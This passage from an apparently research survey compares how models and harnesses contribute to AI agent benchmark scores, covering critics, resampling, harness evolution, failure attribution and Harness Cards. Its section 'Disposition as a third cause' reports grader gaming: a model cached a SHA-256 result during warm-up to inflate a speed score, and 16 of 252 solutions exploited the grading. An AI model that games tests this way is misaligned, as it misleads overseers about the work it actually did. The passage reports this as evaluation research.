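The next table adds two more invented critics to the example: the agent's own model, which tends to accept its own mistakes, and a stronger model.

| Critic | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Final answer right | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30% | 1.0 |
| Random | 48% | 48% | 30% | 2.1 |
| Same model | 90% | 60% | 39% | 1.4 |
| Critic in the example | 90% | 30% | 56% | 2.1 |
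| Stronger model | 95% | 10% | 80% | 2.8 |

Comparing runs with and without a critic gives the critic's total effect. A random critic with the same acceptance rate shows how much of that effect comes from simply sending work back. Using the agent's own model as the critic shows what the harness can achieve without help from another model. If a stronger model does better as the critic, the extra gain should be credited to that model rather than to the harness or the agent's own model.

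Plain resampling tests whether a critic helps more than spending the same compute on extra attempts. The agent makes several fresh attempts and submits one chosen by a simple rule, such as the highest score on its own tests. Both setups should have the same compute budget, including the critic's calls. If a check uses half as much compute as an attempt, 2.1 attempts with checks use as much as 3.1 without. The benchmark's grader must not choose which attempt to submit, because a real user wouldn't have it. In the example, letting the grader pick between two attempts would raise the success rate to 1 − 0.7² = 51%, and the critic would seem to add very little.

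Two further controls help explain a gain. Running the same critic at different times tests the rule for when to call it. Giving the agent the critic's verdict without its comments tests whether the comments help.

Willingness to accept criticism is a poor substitute for that last test. In *DISCERN*, three other models criticised each agent's hypothesis over three rounds. DeepSeek V4 Pro conceded at least one point for 41.7% of its hypotheses, compared with 5.9% for Claude Opus 5. Huang and colleagues warn that frequent concessions don't show that the revisions were better. In one good revision, DeepSeek narrowed a claim about gene regulation after reviewers pointed out that its two measurements covered regions of different sizes.

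### Choosing among five attempts

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran several of these controls on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They used three models in a minimal harness and gave every method five attempts per task. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved. Its two columns come from separate sets of runs, so the single-attempt scores differ slightly.

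| | Without the benchmark's tests | With the benchmark's tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five separate attempts, one chosen | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |

Without the tests, the model that did the work also chose among its five separate attempts. A random choice would score about the same as a single attempt, so the model's judgement added about 4 points. With the tests, a successful attempt was always chosen if there was one, which added about 14 points. The models therefore captured less than a third of the gain from perfect selection.

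Revising earlier work helped much more when the feedback was reliable. Without the grading tests, the agent had only its own reading of the previous attempt, and four rounds of revision added 1.1 points, though GPT-5.4 lost 2.3. With the tests, revision beat five separate attempts for all three models, by an average of 5 points. This shows the value of good feedback, but the scores are not realistic because the agent was revising with the same tests that graded it.

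### AIRA: search and evaluation

Research harnesses often organise repeated attempts as a search. A search policy chooses which earlier solution to work on, and operators turn it into a new one, for example by fixing a bug. AIDE, the harness for Kaggle competitions, alternates between improving its best working solution and debugging broken ones, according to *FML-bench* (2026). Meta's AIRA has a more elaborate policy that also tracks how well each branch of the search has done.

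*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports Meta's lessons from the first version in 2025. When each operator was a single call with a fixed prompt, advanced search policies had no statistically significant advantage over a greedy one. Choosing the final submission by its true test score, rather than by the validation score available to the agent, raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points. Better judgement therefore helped more than better search, although noise in the validation scores may have hidden some of the benefit of search.

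The successor, AIRA2, changed both the operators and the evaluation. Its operators are agents that can run code and debug over many steps. A separate program scores every solution on data whose labels the agents can't see, and the system keeps another hidden set for choosing the final submission. Eight agents, each with its own graphics processor (GPU), work in parallel and build on the best solutions found so far.

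The researchers then removed one component at a time, with three runs on each of 30 Kaggle competitions. The table gives the average percentile on the human leaderboard, where 100 is first place. Every row except the last uses Gemini 3.0 Pro.

| | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Single-call operators | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| No building on earlier solutions | 64.0 | 65.2 |
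| Agents report their own scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Full system with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5 | 83.1 |

The hidden evaluator made the largest difference of the software changes, at 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72 (the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4). Without it, two more days of work produced no improvement. Agents that reported their own scores used changing data splits, so a lucky split could make a poor solution look good and send the search in the wrong direction. Bugs could also mislead the search, and in one case faulty evaluation code gave perfect validation scores and ruined the rest of the run's search.

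The row in which the system doesn't build on earlier solutions is a resampling control. It used the same eight GPUs for the same time, but every attempt started afresh and the hidden evaluator picked the best. The full system beat this control by 7.8 points after 24 hours and 10.8 after 72. This agrees with the Terminal-Bench results, where revising earlier work beat separate attempts once the feedback was reliable. AIRA2 didn't test fresh starts with self-reported scores, so the experiment can't show whether building on earlier solutions would still help when the scores are unreliable.

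Replacing Gemini 3.0 with 3.1 added 9.7 points after 24 hours, somewhat more than building on earlier solutions and less than the evaluator. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 to 4 points, so the order of effects this close is uncertain. The effects also shouldn't be summed, because each is the loss from removing one part while the others remain.

### AiScientist: extra rounds and shared records

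More rounds of work can cost a lot and achieve little. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared their system, AiScientist, with the two original PaperBench harnesses, a plain loop and a longer-running one that bans finishing early. With GLM-5 as the model, the plain loop scored 22.6% at $4.90 per paper, and the longer-running harness scored 22.4% at $54.90. AiScientist scored 33.7% at $12.20.

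AiScientist has an orchestrator that calls specialist agents to read the paper, plan, write code and run experiments. The specialists save their plans, experiment logs and diagnoses in files for later agents to read. Without these files, the PaperBench score fell by 6.4 points. On MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 Kaggle competitions, the medal rate fell from 82% to 50%, although almost as many submissions were valid. The files seem to matter most for improving a solution that already works.

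Even without the shared files, AiScientist scored 4.7 points more than the plain loop on PaperBench. Chen and colleagues attribute this to dividing the work among specialists, but the two systems also differ in their prompts and tools. Grading all 20 papers once cost about $832, which limited how often the researchers could repeat the experiment.

These tests don't measure the effect of a critic separately, because in AiScientist the specialist that runs experiments also diagnoses their failures. Higher-scoring runs spent a larger share of their steps on validation and a smaller share on experiments than lower-scoring runs did. That could mean that checking helps, or that agents have more time to check when the work is going well.

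### Sibyl: reviews without a clean ablation

Sibyl comes closer to a test of reviewers, because it has separate critic, skeptic and supervisor roles, debates about results, and gates that can stop a project from moving on. One gate blocked an iteration because its review score was missing and sent the project back for review. Sibyl also has versions with parts switched off, but Wang and colleagues say these are not clean ablations. The version without debates ran a single small pilot, and the one without validation exists only as a configuration file. The effect of Sibyl's reviewers on the quality of its research is therefore unknown.

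The project records show that review scores can be a poor guide to progress. One automated reviewer gave both drafts the same overall score in 20 of 22 consecutive pairs, even when serious objections remained. In a failed attempt to replicate earlier work, the writing score reached 8 out of 10 while the critic's score fell to 5. Several supposedly independent runs had produced identical result files, which a reviewer who saw only the paper would have had trouble noticing.

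Wang and colleagues argue that the reviewers' objections are more useful than their scores because they lead to new experiments. Experiments and controls made up 64% of the tasks in the next plan after the internal review score fell, 56% after it rose and 58% after it stayed the same. This is weak evidence that bad reviews changed what the system did next. A stronger test would run the same projects with and without the reviewers, at the same cost, and have people check the resulting claims without knowing which runs had reviewers.

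### Evolved harnesses against repeated attempts

Some researchers now have an agent improve the harness. The agent reads records of earlier runs, edits the prompts, tools or control software, tests the new version and repeats. Because it attempts the same tasks many times, a higher score may come from the repeated attempts rather than from a better harness.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* tested this directly on Terminal-Bench by giving an existing method for evolving harnesses the same five attempts per task as simpler approaches. Without the benchmark's tests, the evolved harness scored 67.4%, compared with 68.2% for the original harness and 72.3% for choosing among five separate attempts. With the tests, at least one of the five attempts under harness evolution succeeded on 79.0% of tasks, compared with 82.0% for separate attempts and 87.1% for repeated revision.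 The comparison matched the number of attempts but didn't count the tokens used by the agents that analysed the runs and edited the harness, so evolution probably had the larger token budget.

This comparison could be unfair to evolution, because a good harness can be reused on new tasks, while resampling requires extra attempts on each one. So the researchers evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, chose the best on 10 more and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% before and after evolution. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With so few tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a few points. The researchers had also switched off the part of the method that looks for ready-made harnesses elsewhere, so the result applies only to learning from the agent's own runs.

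Li and colleagues found some transfer in long research tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 revised the Claude Code harness over four rounds, using runs by LongCat-2.0 on three AutoLab tasks about making software faster. The new harness raised LongCat's avg@3 by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on the other tasks of the same type. It also raised GPT-5.5's avg@3 by 0.03, but brought no clear gain on other kinds of task. The study compared the new harness only with the original, so it can't show whether putting the same effort into more attempts would have done as well. Opus 4.8 was also a stronger model than LongCat, and may have passed on some of its judgement through the new instructions.

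The new harness included instructions to find out what the grader rewards, save every verified improvement and restore the best version before finishing. It also issued the reminder after every five commits. On one task, the agent responded to this reminder by rewriting its Python program in C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. The reminder contained no assessment of the program, so any credit belongs to the rule that triggered the reminder and to the model that produced the idea of a rewrite. This is a single case, so it can't show how often such a reminder helps.

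Harness evolution did much better when the agent adapted the harness to a single long game. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* tested this on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where agents must work out unfamiliar rules by playing. Scores reflect how far the agent gets and how efficiently it plays compared with humans. With 2,000 actions per game, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 in a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could update its stored notes, and 77.5 when it could also write its own tools and instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 in the same three setups.

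On five longer games from EdgeBench, with 12 hours for each, adapting the harness raised Opus 4.8's average from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4's from 45.9 to 49.8. These gains are smaller and come from two runs per game. The games give frequent, reliable feedback, and tools built for one environment help in them. Many optimization tasks in research share these features, so adapting a harness to one long project may be more promising than looking for one that is better at everything.

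### HarnessOpt-Bench

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, turned harness improvement into a benchmark. An optimizer, which is a model in a coding harness, edits the harness of a second agent whose model stays fixed. It can test its edits on two sets of practice cases, but the final score comes from cases it never sees. The score is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

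gain = (final score − starting score) / (1 − starting score).

Five models worked as optimizers in three coding harnesses each, on four tasks with three runs per combination, for a total of 180 runs.

The gain shrank as the starting harness improved. On GAIA, the average gain was 0.31 when starting from a harness that did nothing, 0.16 from one that scored 0.475, and 0.02 from one that scored 0.596. The pattern was the same on Terminal-Bench, with average gains of 0.31, 0.13 and 0.02. A large improvement over a weak harness is therefore poor evidence that the method could improve a good one.

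The optimized harnesses didn't always beat existing ones. On OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about business documents, the best optimizer raised the score from 0.34 to about 0.78, compared with 0.73 for the best of five existing harnesses. On Terminal-Bench, the best optimizer reached about 0.45, while unmodified OpenCode scored 0.61.

Improving a harness is itself a research task, so the experiment also helps separate the model's contribution from the harness's. Two of the coding harnesses ran with all five optimizer models. Averaged over the four tasks, the optimizer model accounts for about 85% of the variance in gain, its coding harness for 7%, and interaction plus noise for 8%. The large model share is unsurprising because the models ranged from GPT-5.6 Terra to Claude Opus 5. Developers' own harnesses had no consistent advantage. They beat OpenCode in 10 of 20 comparisons and mini-SWE-agent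 in 6 of 20.

An optimizer also acts as a critic when it chooses which version to submit. In 115 of the 162 runs with a validation score, the submitted harness scored lower on the hidden cases than the best validation score seen during the search. The highest of several noisy validation scores partly reflects luck, as best@3 does. Ursekar and colleagues note that the hidden cases may simply have been harder.

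Some of the improvement may also come from repeated attempts inside the new harness. In one run on OfficeQA, Claude Opus 5 first had the agent answer each question three times in parallel and merge the answers. It later fixed problems with tool calls and formatting, but each of its last three edits only added one more attempt, for a total of six. Running the original harness six times per question and merging the answers the same way would show how much the other edits contributed.

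## How to tell whether the model or the harness caused a failure

A log often shows what went wrong in a failed run but not whether the model or the harness was responsible. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) describes an agent in Claude Code whose training job crashed, and the log file then stopped changing. The agent checked the file at least six times over the next eight hours. It noticed the timestamp hadn't changed, but decided the output was probably buffered and kept waiting.

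The failure looks like the model's, because the model had the evidence it needed and misread it. But a harness that raised an alert when a log stopped changing might also have prevented the failure. Finding out which change would have helped requires making it and running the agent again.

### Labelling a failure and testing its cause

Most explanations of agent failures are labels that a person or a language model assigns after reading the log of a finished run, as Xu and colleagues did for AutoLab's zero scores. Testing an explanation means restoring the run to an earlier point, changing one thing and letting the agent continue.

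Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label can't separate a cause from something that happened in the same run. They cite a study that found that verification failures were common even in successful runs. They had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found a single paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued running the same agent from there, and the other found three.

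Labels are still useful for deciding what to test if they describe the agent's behaviour and not just the outcome. *Self-Harness* (2026) notes that two runs can both end in a timeout or a missing file but need different changes to the harness, because the agents went wrong in different ways.

### How accurately judges find the responsible step

Who&When, a 2025 dataset, contains failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Annotators marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The responsible step is the earliest one that, if corrected on its own, would have turned the failure into a success.

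Language models are much better at identifying which agent caused a failure than which step did. *FALAT* (2026), a method that traces how steps depend on each other, identified the right agent in 68% of runs by automatically generated systems and 73% of runs by hand-built ones. It identified the exact step in 46.0% and 29.1% of those runs, respectively, compared with 38.8% and 18.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 without the method.

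Newer models still miss the step that caused the failure in most runs. *ReCast* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B read the logs one step at a time. The models found the responsible step in 30% to 32% of the runs by generated systems and 17% to 21% of the others. On TraceElephant, a similar dataset from 2026, they found it in 11% to 29% of runs.

These figures measure agreement with human annotators, whose own accuracy is unknown. Errors within a long run depend on each other, so two people can reasonably blame different steps.

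*Who&When Pro* (2026), a successor, avoids this problem by creating the failures. It replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen step and then injected an error, so the step where each of the 12,326 failures began is known. However, an injected error can leave other clues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one of the systems, the agent's recorded reasoning stops at the injected error, so a judge could find that step without understanding the failure.

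### Restarting a run from the middle

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested labels by restarting agents from intermediate points in failed runs and estimating the probability of success from each point. If the probability is 60% both before and after a step, that step did no harm, however bad it looks in the log.

One study plotted the agent's chance of success over the course of 107 failed runs, using two open-weight models on coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Four leading language models then acted as judges and labelled the mistakes. For 66% of the labels, the agent's chance of success did not fall at the labelled step, and only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. Judges from different model families agreed on the exact step in 21 of 57 cases. The newest judges also found mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs by one agent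 and all 10 by the other.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) keeps all the actions before a step, has the same model choose that step again, and measures how the outcomes change. So far, the method has been validated only on synthetic examples with known causes.

A single successful restart is weak evidence, because the unchanged agent might also have succeeded on another try. Suppose a correction raises the chance of success from 30% to 60%. Detecting this four times in five takes about

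*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.3² ≈ 39

continuations with the correction and 39 without it. That is affordable for a short bug fix but expensive for a research task that runs for hours.

The restored state also has to match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment and continued each one with a fixed program in place of a language model. Restored copies of a state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position of the random-number generator that decided when a tool failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original run. The final grades were the same throughout, so checking only the grades would have missed the problem.

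After finding the step where a run failed, an evaluator can test whether the model or the harness was responsible by changing each from the same restored state. With invented numbers, the agent waiting on its crashed job might go on to succeed 20% of the time if nothing changed. An alert from the harness raises this to 70%, a stronger model given the same context raises it to 60%, and both changes together raise it to 75%. Either change alone prevents many of the failures, so neither the model nor the harness is the sole cause. The alert adds 50 percentage points for the original model but only 15 for the stronger one, the same kind of interaction as in whole-run scores.

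A harness can contribute to a failure through how it presents text, as well as through which text it includes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment on mathematics and logic problems that moved wrong claims, unchanged, from the model's own reasoning to a message from a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. An agent's harness labels such text, so an uncorrected error may be partly the harness's fault even when the error was in the model's context.

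### ResearchGym's three explanations

ResearchGym tests whether agents can improve on published research. Garikaparthi and colleagues took five machine-learning papers from 2025 and removed each paper's main method from its code, leaving the data, the grading scripts and baselines from earlier methods. They ran GPT-5 in a simple ReAct loop three times per task, with 12 hours and $10 for each run. The agent beat the best baseline in only one of the 15 runs, although that run also beat the published method.

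They considered three explanations for the poor results: too little budget, missing information about what to try, and an inadequate harness. The table gives average scores as a fraction of the published method's, counting missing results as zero. The first row averages three runs per task, and the other rows use one run per task.

| | Model | Limits | Average score | Sub-tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
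| Standard harness | GPT-5 | 12 hours, $10 | 0.39 | 26.5% |
| With a hint | GPT-5 | 12 hours, $10 | 0.53 | 56.2% |
| With parallel jobs | GPT-5 | 12 hours, $10 | 0.13 | 11.2% |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.5 | 24 hours, $20 | 0.24 | 43.2% |
| Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | 24 hours, $20 | 0.62 | 62.6% |

The researchers tested the effect of the budget by resuming the best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10. The results did not improve, and the agent spent much of the extra time on retries. This is good evidence that those five runs had stalled. It doesn't show that more time would be useless in general, because the best runs had the least room to improve and each agent continued from its existing approach.

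To test whether missing information caused failures, the researchers gave the agent a short description of the published method's main idea. In two runs, the agent implemented the idea successfully but still scored below the baselines. On a reinforcement-learning task, the agent's plan showed that it understood the idea, but its program never generated any of the training data the method needed. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that carrying out an idea is a bigger obstacle than finding one. These cases support that conclusion, but the average score and the completion rate both rose, so the hint may still have helped. With one run per task and very noisy scores, the experiment can't show whether it did.

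The harness test is the least conclusive. Claude Code and Codex ran with different models and twice the budget, so their results don't show the effect of the harness alone. Running GPT-5 in Codex with the original limits would have been a fairer test. The only harness change tested with the same model was a tool for running experiments in parallel, and results with it were worse. The tool could have saved time, but only if the model knew how to use it. In one run, the agent started three jobs, took their empty logs as a sign of failure and cancelled all three after 52 minutes.

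### Process scores

Li and colleagues calculated three scores for how each run progressed, using recorded test results instead of a judge's opinion. The runs covered seven models on AutoLab's 36 tasks, all in Claude Code.

Solution framing measures how quickly an agent reaches a strong result. If *h* is the best score so far at each version of the work, then

framing = ⅓ × (mean *h* over versions 1–5 + mean *h* over versions 6–10 + mean *h* over versions 11–20).

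If the agent stops early, its last value of *h* fills the remaining places.

Execution is the share of versions that run and give correct results, with deductions for failed builds along the way. One failed build cuts a version's credit to 0.85, and four or more cut it to 0.5.

Feedback control is the average of retention and recovery. Retention is the final score divided by the highest score the agent reached. Recovery is the share of a drop in score that the agent regains, divided by the number of versions it needs, with a further deduction for extra tests in between. If the score never drops, feedback control equals retention.

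GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar final scores but different profiles:

| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Final score (avg@3) | 0.663 | 0.652 |
| Solution framing | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| Execution | 0.958 | 0.889 |
| Feedback control | 0.858 | 0.920 |
| Recovery after a drop | 0.614 | 0.323 |
| Versions evaluated per run | 10.1 | 2.5 |

Li and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 as stronger in execution and Gemini as stronger in feedback control, but the second description is misleading, as they partly acknowledge. Gemini recovered less well from drops in score, but it had few chances to suffer one because it produced so few versions. The feedback control score can penalise an agent for experimenting, because an agent that never risks a change gets 1, while one that loses some of its score and regains it two versions later gets at most 0.75.

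Models can also reach equal framing scores in different ways. On average, Gemini's first version scored 84% of its eventual best, compared with 45% for GPT-5.5. And because the framing score depends on measured results, a good idea with a poor implementation counts as poor framing.

All the models ran in Claude Code, so the differences between them can be attributed to the models, but only within that harness. Running the models in a second harness helps show which traits are stable. Gemini also took very few steps in terminus-2, AutoLab's original harness, so its short runs are probably due more to the model than to Claude Code.

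### Erasing the agent's memory

The halfway restart by Li and colleagues, described earlier, comes closer to testing cause. They compared only the next version of the work, because an agent that ran longer could have rebuilt the memory it had lost. For each of the seven models, keeping the memory helped on more of the 32 usable tasks than it hurt.

Individual runs show how memory can help or mislead a model. On a sorting task, GPT-5.5 without its memory went back to a method it had already found to score poorly. On a cryptography task, DeepSeek V4 Pro had tried a better algorithm once, measured it as slow and given up on it. A copy of the model with no memory of that attempt tried the algorithm again and got it to work.

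This experiment shows that the agent's next step depended on its history, but not how much of the credit belongs to the model and how much to the harness. The model made the discoveries and wrote the notes, while the harness stored the history and returned it to the model. Swapping notes between models would help separate their contributions. Li and colleagues did this with lessons carried from one task to another. Lessons written by GLM-5.2 helped GLM-5.2 but not the weaker LongCat-2.0, so the benefit depended on which model read the lessons as well as on their content.

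### Failure patterns that follow the harness

If different models fail in the same way when they use the same harness, the harness is a likely cause. Vats and Golev report such patterns in a coding experiment with two models and three harnesses. Failed runs in Goose usually ended when the agent stopped without claiming to have finished. OpenHands had more runs in which the agent either declared success but failed the tests or ran out of turns. OpenCode had more timeouts than either of those failures.

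Part of this pattern comes from the definitions. A run counts as a false claim of success only if the agent calls a function to say that it has finished. Goose and OpenCode had no such failures in 200 runs, which may simply mean that their agents don't call that function. OpenCode also couldn't run out of turns, because it had no turn limit. Merging the categories removes most of this problem. The table counts failures out of 50 runs and leaves out crashes:

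| | Stopped by itself | Reached a time or turn limit |
|---|---|---|
| Goose, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 20 | 4 |
| Goose, MiniMax M2.5 | 15 | 15 |
| OpenCode, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 15 | 5 |
| OpenCode, MiniMax M2.5 | 16 | 10 |
| OpenHands, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 9 | 11 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax M2.5 | 9 | 12 |

OpenHands still differs from the other two harnesses with both models, which suggests that the harness has a real effect. Goose's pattern depends on the model, since MiniMax reached a limit almost four times as often as Qwen with Goose.

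In other experiments, failures appeared when only the harness changed. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) tested models on the same tasks with simple and more demanding harness prompts. Under the demanding prompts, 25 of 26 failures by Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-122B were format violations. The models generally understood the tasks but added explanations where the harness required only an answer in a fixed format.

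A harness can also change how an agent fails without changing how often. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a GLM model acted too early in 66% of cases in one harness and 29% in another. But in the second harness it also failed to act at all in 37% of cases, so its overall failure rate hardly changed. An evaluator who compared only the overall failure rates would miss this effect.

A failure that persists across several harnesses is less likely to come from a fault in any one of them. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) ran four models on 58 series of coding requests, first in mini-SWE-agent and then in three other harnesses. None of the other three raised any model's success rate, and 67% to 90% of the results stayed the same. This suggests that the models caused the failures, although all four harnesses could lack the same useful feature.

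### Measures of how the harness performs

Zhang and colleagues propose three measures for identifying which part of a harness caused a change in score. The recovery rate is the probability that an agent returns to useful work within *k* steps of a detected problem, such as a tool error or a rejected patch. They recommend reporting it for *k* = 1, 3, 5 and 10. Context retention is the share of relevant files, tests and constraints that the context contains at each step. The third measure is control lag, introduced earlier.

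These measures have not been tested. Zhang and colleagues describe any link between them and the score as correlation, not cause, and suggest switching parts of the harness on and off one at a time.

Context retention could be the most useful of the three for dividing responsibility. If an agent breaks a constraint that was missing from its context, the harness is the more likely cause. If the constraint was there, the failure more likely came from the model or from how the harness presented the constraint. The recovery rate is harder to interpret because it depends on both the model's skill and which problems the harness detects. A harness that detects many trivial errors could have a high recovery rate without being any better at handling serious ones.

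### Disposition as a third cause

A model may also do something other than the work it was given. In the experiment with lessons from earlier tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to speed up SHA-256, a standard hashing algorithm. It stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test, which raised its best@3 by 0.62 without making the algorithm faster. Li and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 classify each model's best solution to each task in their main comparison. It classified 16 of the 252 solutions as exploiting weaknesses in the grading, including eight from GPT-5.5.

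The models shared one harness and one set of tasks, so they may differ in how readily they take shortcuts. But a log may not show whether a model took a shortcut because it couldn't find a real solution or because the shortcut was easier. An evaluator could block the shortcut and run the model again. If the model then solved the task properly, it probably didn't take the shortcut for lack of ability.

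## What an evaluation should report about the harness

Nobody can repeat an agent's run, or test why it failed, without knowing how its harness worked. Zhang and colleagues say developers rarely disclose this. They want every benchmark score to come with a Harness Card, a structured description of the software around the model.

### The Harness Card

The card has seven parts, which they call layers. The table condenses the minimum they would disclose for each:

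| Layer | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Execution | Computing environment, file and network access, time limits, maximum steps |
| Tools | List of tools, how the harness describes them, error messages, which errors it retries |
| Context | Size limit, order of the material, summaries, retrieval, lasting memory, caching |
| Scheduling | The agent's loop, stopping rule, retries, delegation, return to earlier versions |
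| Observability | Logs, checkpoints, whether someone can audit a failure afterwards |
| Verification | Output checks, self-checking, tests, detection of anomalies |
| Governance | Permissions, banned actions, handling of secrets, points where a human must approve |

The layers are a checklist and don't restrict how developers design their harnesses. But the list leaves out several things that affect scores on research tasks. It has no entry for the system prompt, although a new prompt probably explains part of Kimi K2.6's rise from 0.21 to 0.64 on AutoLab. It includes time limits, step limits and self-checking, but not how much of the time and steps the agent used or which model does the checking.

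*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026) proposes a similar record, called a resource envelope, for studies of how to allocate a computing budget. The envelope lists the budget allowed separately from the budget used, along with what information the system could see, how it chose its final answer and what resources went into developing the system.

Emadi tested the record on a study by Snell and colleagues, who adjusted their method to the difficulty of each question. They reported matching a simpler method's accuracy with up to four times less computation. But they generated 2,048 answers to each question to estimate its difficulty, and they left that computation out of their total. A user who had to include it might save nothing.

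### A sample card

The next card combines the two proposals and adds a few entries. It describes an invented research agent that attempted 36 tasks.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models | Research: Model A, high reasoning effort. Critic: Model B, medium effort. Summaries of the history: Model A, low effort |
| Harness | Version 2.3, tested 1–9 October |
| Harness development | 40 trial runs on 10 other tasks, all with Model A |
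| Prompts | Full text published. They tell the agent to keep improving its solution until time runs out |
| Tools | Shell, file editor, job scheduler. No internet access |
| Context | Up to 150,000 tokens. The harness then summarises older steps and reloads the agent's notes |
| Budget given | 12 hours, $40 and one graphics processor per run |
| Budget used | Median 7 hours and $22. Nine of 108 runs reached a limit |
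| Critic | Runs before each submission. Sees the files and logs but not the grader. Rejected 41% of submissions |
| Retries | Up to three for a failed tool call. The clock stops during provider outages |
| Stopping rule | The critic accepts a submission, or the run reaches a limit |
| Final version | The accepted version, or at a limit the one with the best score on the agent's own validation data |
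| Reruns | Three runs per task, with every score published |
| Human help | None during runs, except that staff restarted two after a server failure |

Each role needs its own model entry because the critic here is a different model. If Model B is stronger than Model A, some of the score is due to Model B, and a leaderboard that listed only Model A would not show this.

The entry on development shows that the team tuned the harness with Model A. A rival model tested in the same harness might do worse for that reason alone. The budget entries show that only nine runs reached a limit, so a higher limit would probably have changed few results unless the agent also planned its work differently.

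The card should also list small context settings. OpenAI reports that two settings in its API improved GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. One kept the model's earlier reasoning, and the other enabled compaction, which shortens the history. Two teams could name the same model and game-playing program but get different scores because these settings differed.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest a measure that could go on the card: the share of the model's outputs that the harness can parse without intervening. It would quickly expose some bad pairings of model and harness. For SWE-Lego in OpenCode, the share would have been very low because most runs contained no valid action. Readers would then have known not to treat the 8.4% score as a measure of the model's ability to fix bugs.

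Companies may object that their harnesses are trade secrets, and Zhang and colleagues accept that vendors have strong reasons to compete on this software. But competitors would learn little from most of the sample card, such as the number of reruns, the budget used or the amount of human help.

The prompts and the context policy are more sensitive. A company that won't publish a prompt could publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the text, so readers could see whether two scores used the same prompt. It could also let an outside evaluator read the prompt itself. Emadi recommends marking missing information as unknown or deliberately excluded and stating how the gap affects the comparison. Customers can still use a score obtained with a secret prompt to judge how well the product works, but it is weaker evidence about the model.

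Developers also update their harnesses often, but a card only has to describe the version that produced the score. Li and colleagues list the versions they used (Claude Code 2.1.152, OpenCode 1.17.18, Codex 0.142.4 and Kimi Code 0.24.1) and the dates of their tests. The harness could fill in most of a card automatically at the start and end of each run.

A more serious objection is that disclosure doesn't separate the model's contribution from the harness's. If two agents differ in their model, prompt, critic and time limit, their cards show four possible causes of a difference in score but give no way to choose among them. Zhang and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they say that comparing two cards can help a reader tell whether the difference comes from the model, the harness or their interaction. The cards are useful for designing an experiment that can separate these causes.

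### Matching the design to the claim

The simplest experiment runs every model in the same harness (a locked harness). One standard harness for the whole field would be cheap and easy to explain, but the ranking would depend on which harness evaluators chose. On AutoLab, GPT-5.4 would have come first of four models with pi-mono and last with the modified mini-SWE-agent.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends always grading outputs in the same way, but using identical prompts and settings only when the evaluation's purpose requires it. NAAIMES is an international network for AI evaluation whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Evaluators measuring what a model is capable of may have to adapt the prompt to it, because its performance on a prompt that works badly for it is weak evidence of what it could do.

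A locked harness also has to stay the same over time. When an evaluator upgrades it, new models will get an advantage over old ones tested only in the earlier version. Running a few models in both versions would show how much of a rise in scores came from the upgrade.

A crossed design runs every model in every harness, so it can estimate the effect of each and the interaction between them. Zhang and colleagues recommend using at least two models and two harnesses, and keeping the task order, computing environment, grading script, model settings and stopping rules the same throughout. For research agents, fixing the stopping rules is usually a mistake, because they are part of the harness and may be one of the main reasons that harnesses differ on long tasks. It is better to give every model-harness pair the same limits on time and money and let each harness apply its own stopping rule within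 them.

Emadi distinguishes two fair ways to make such comparisons. A controlled comparison changes one part and keeps everything else fixed, which shows the effect of that part but may handicap a model that needs different prompts. A deployment comparison gives the team a similar opportunity to tune the prompts and tools separately for each model. This shows which system works best, but the difference can't be credited to the model alone. An evaluator who has the resources to run both comparisons should report both.

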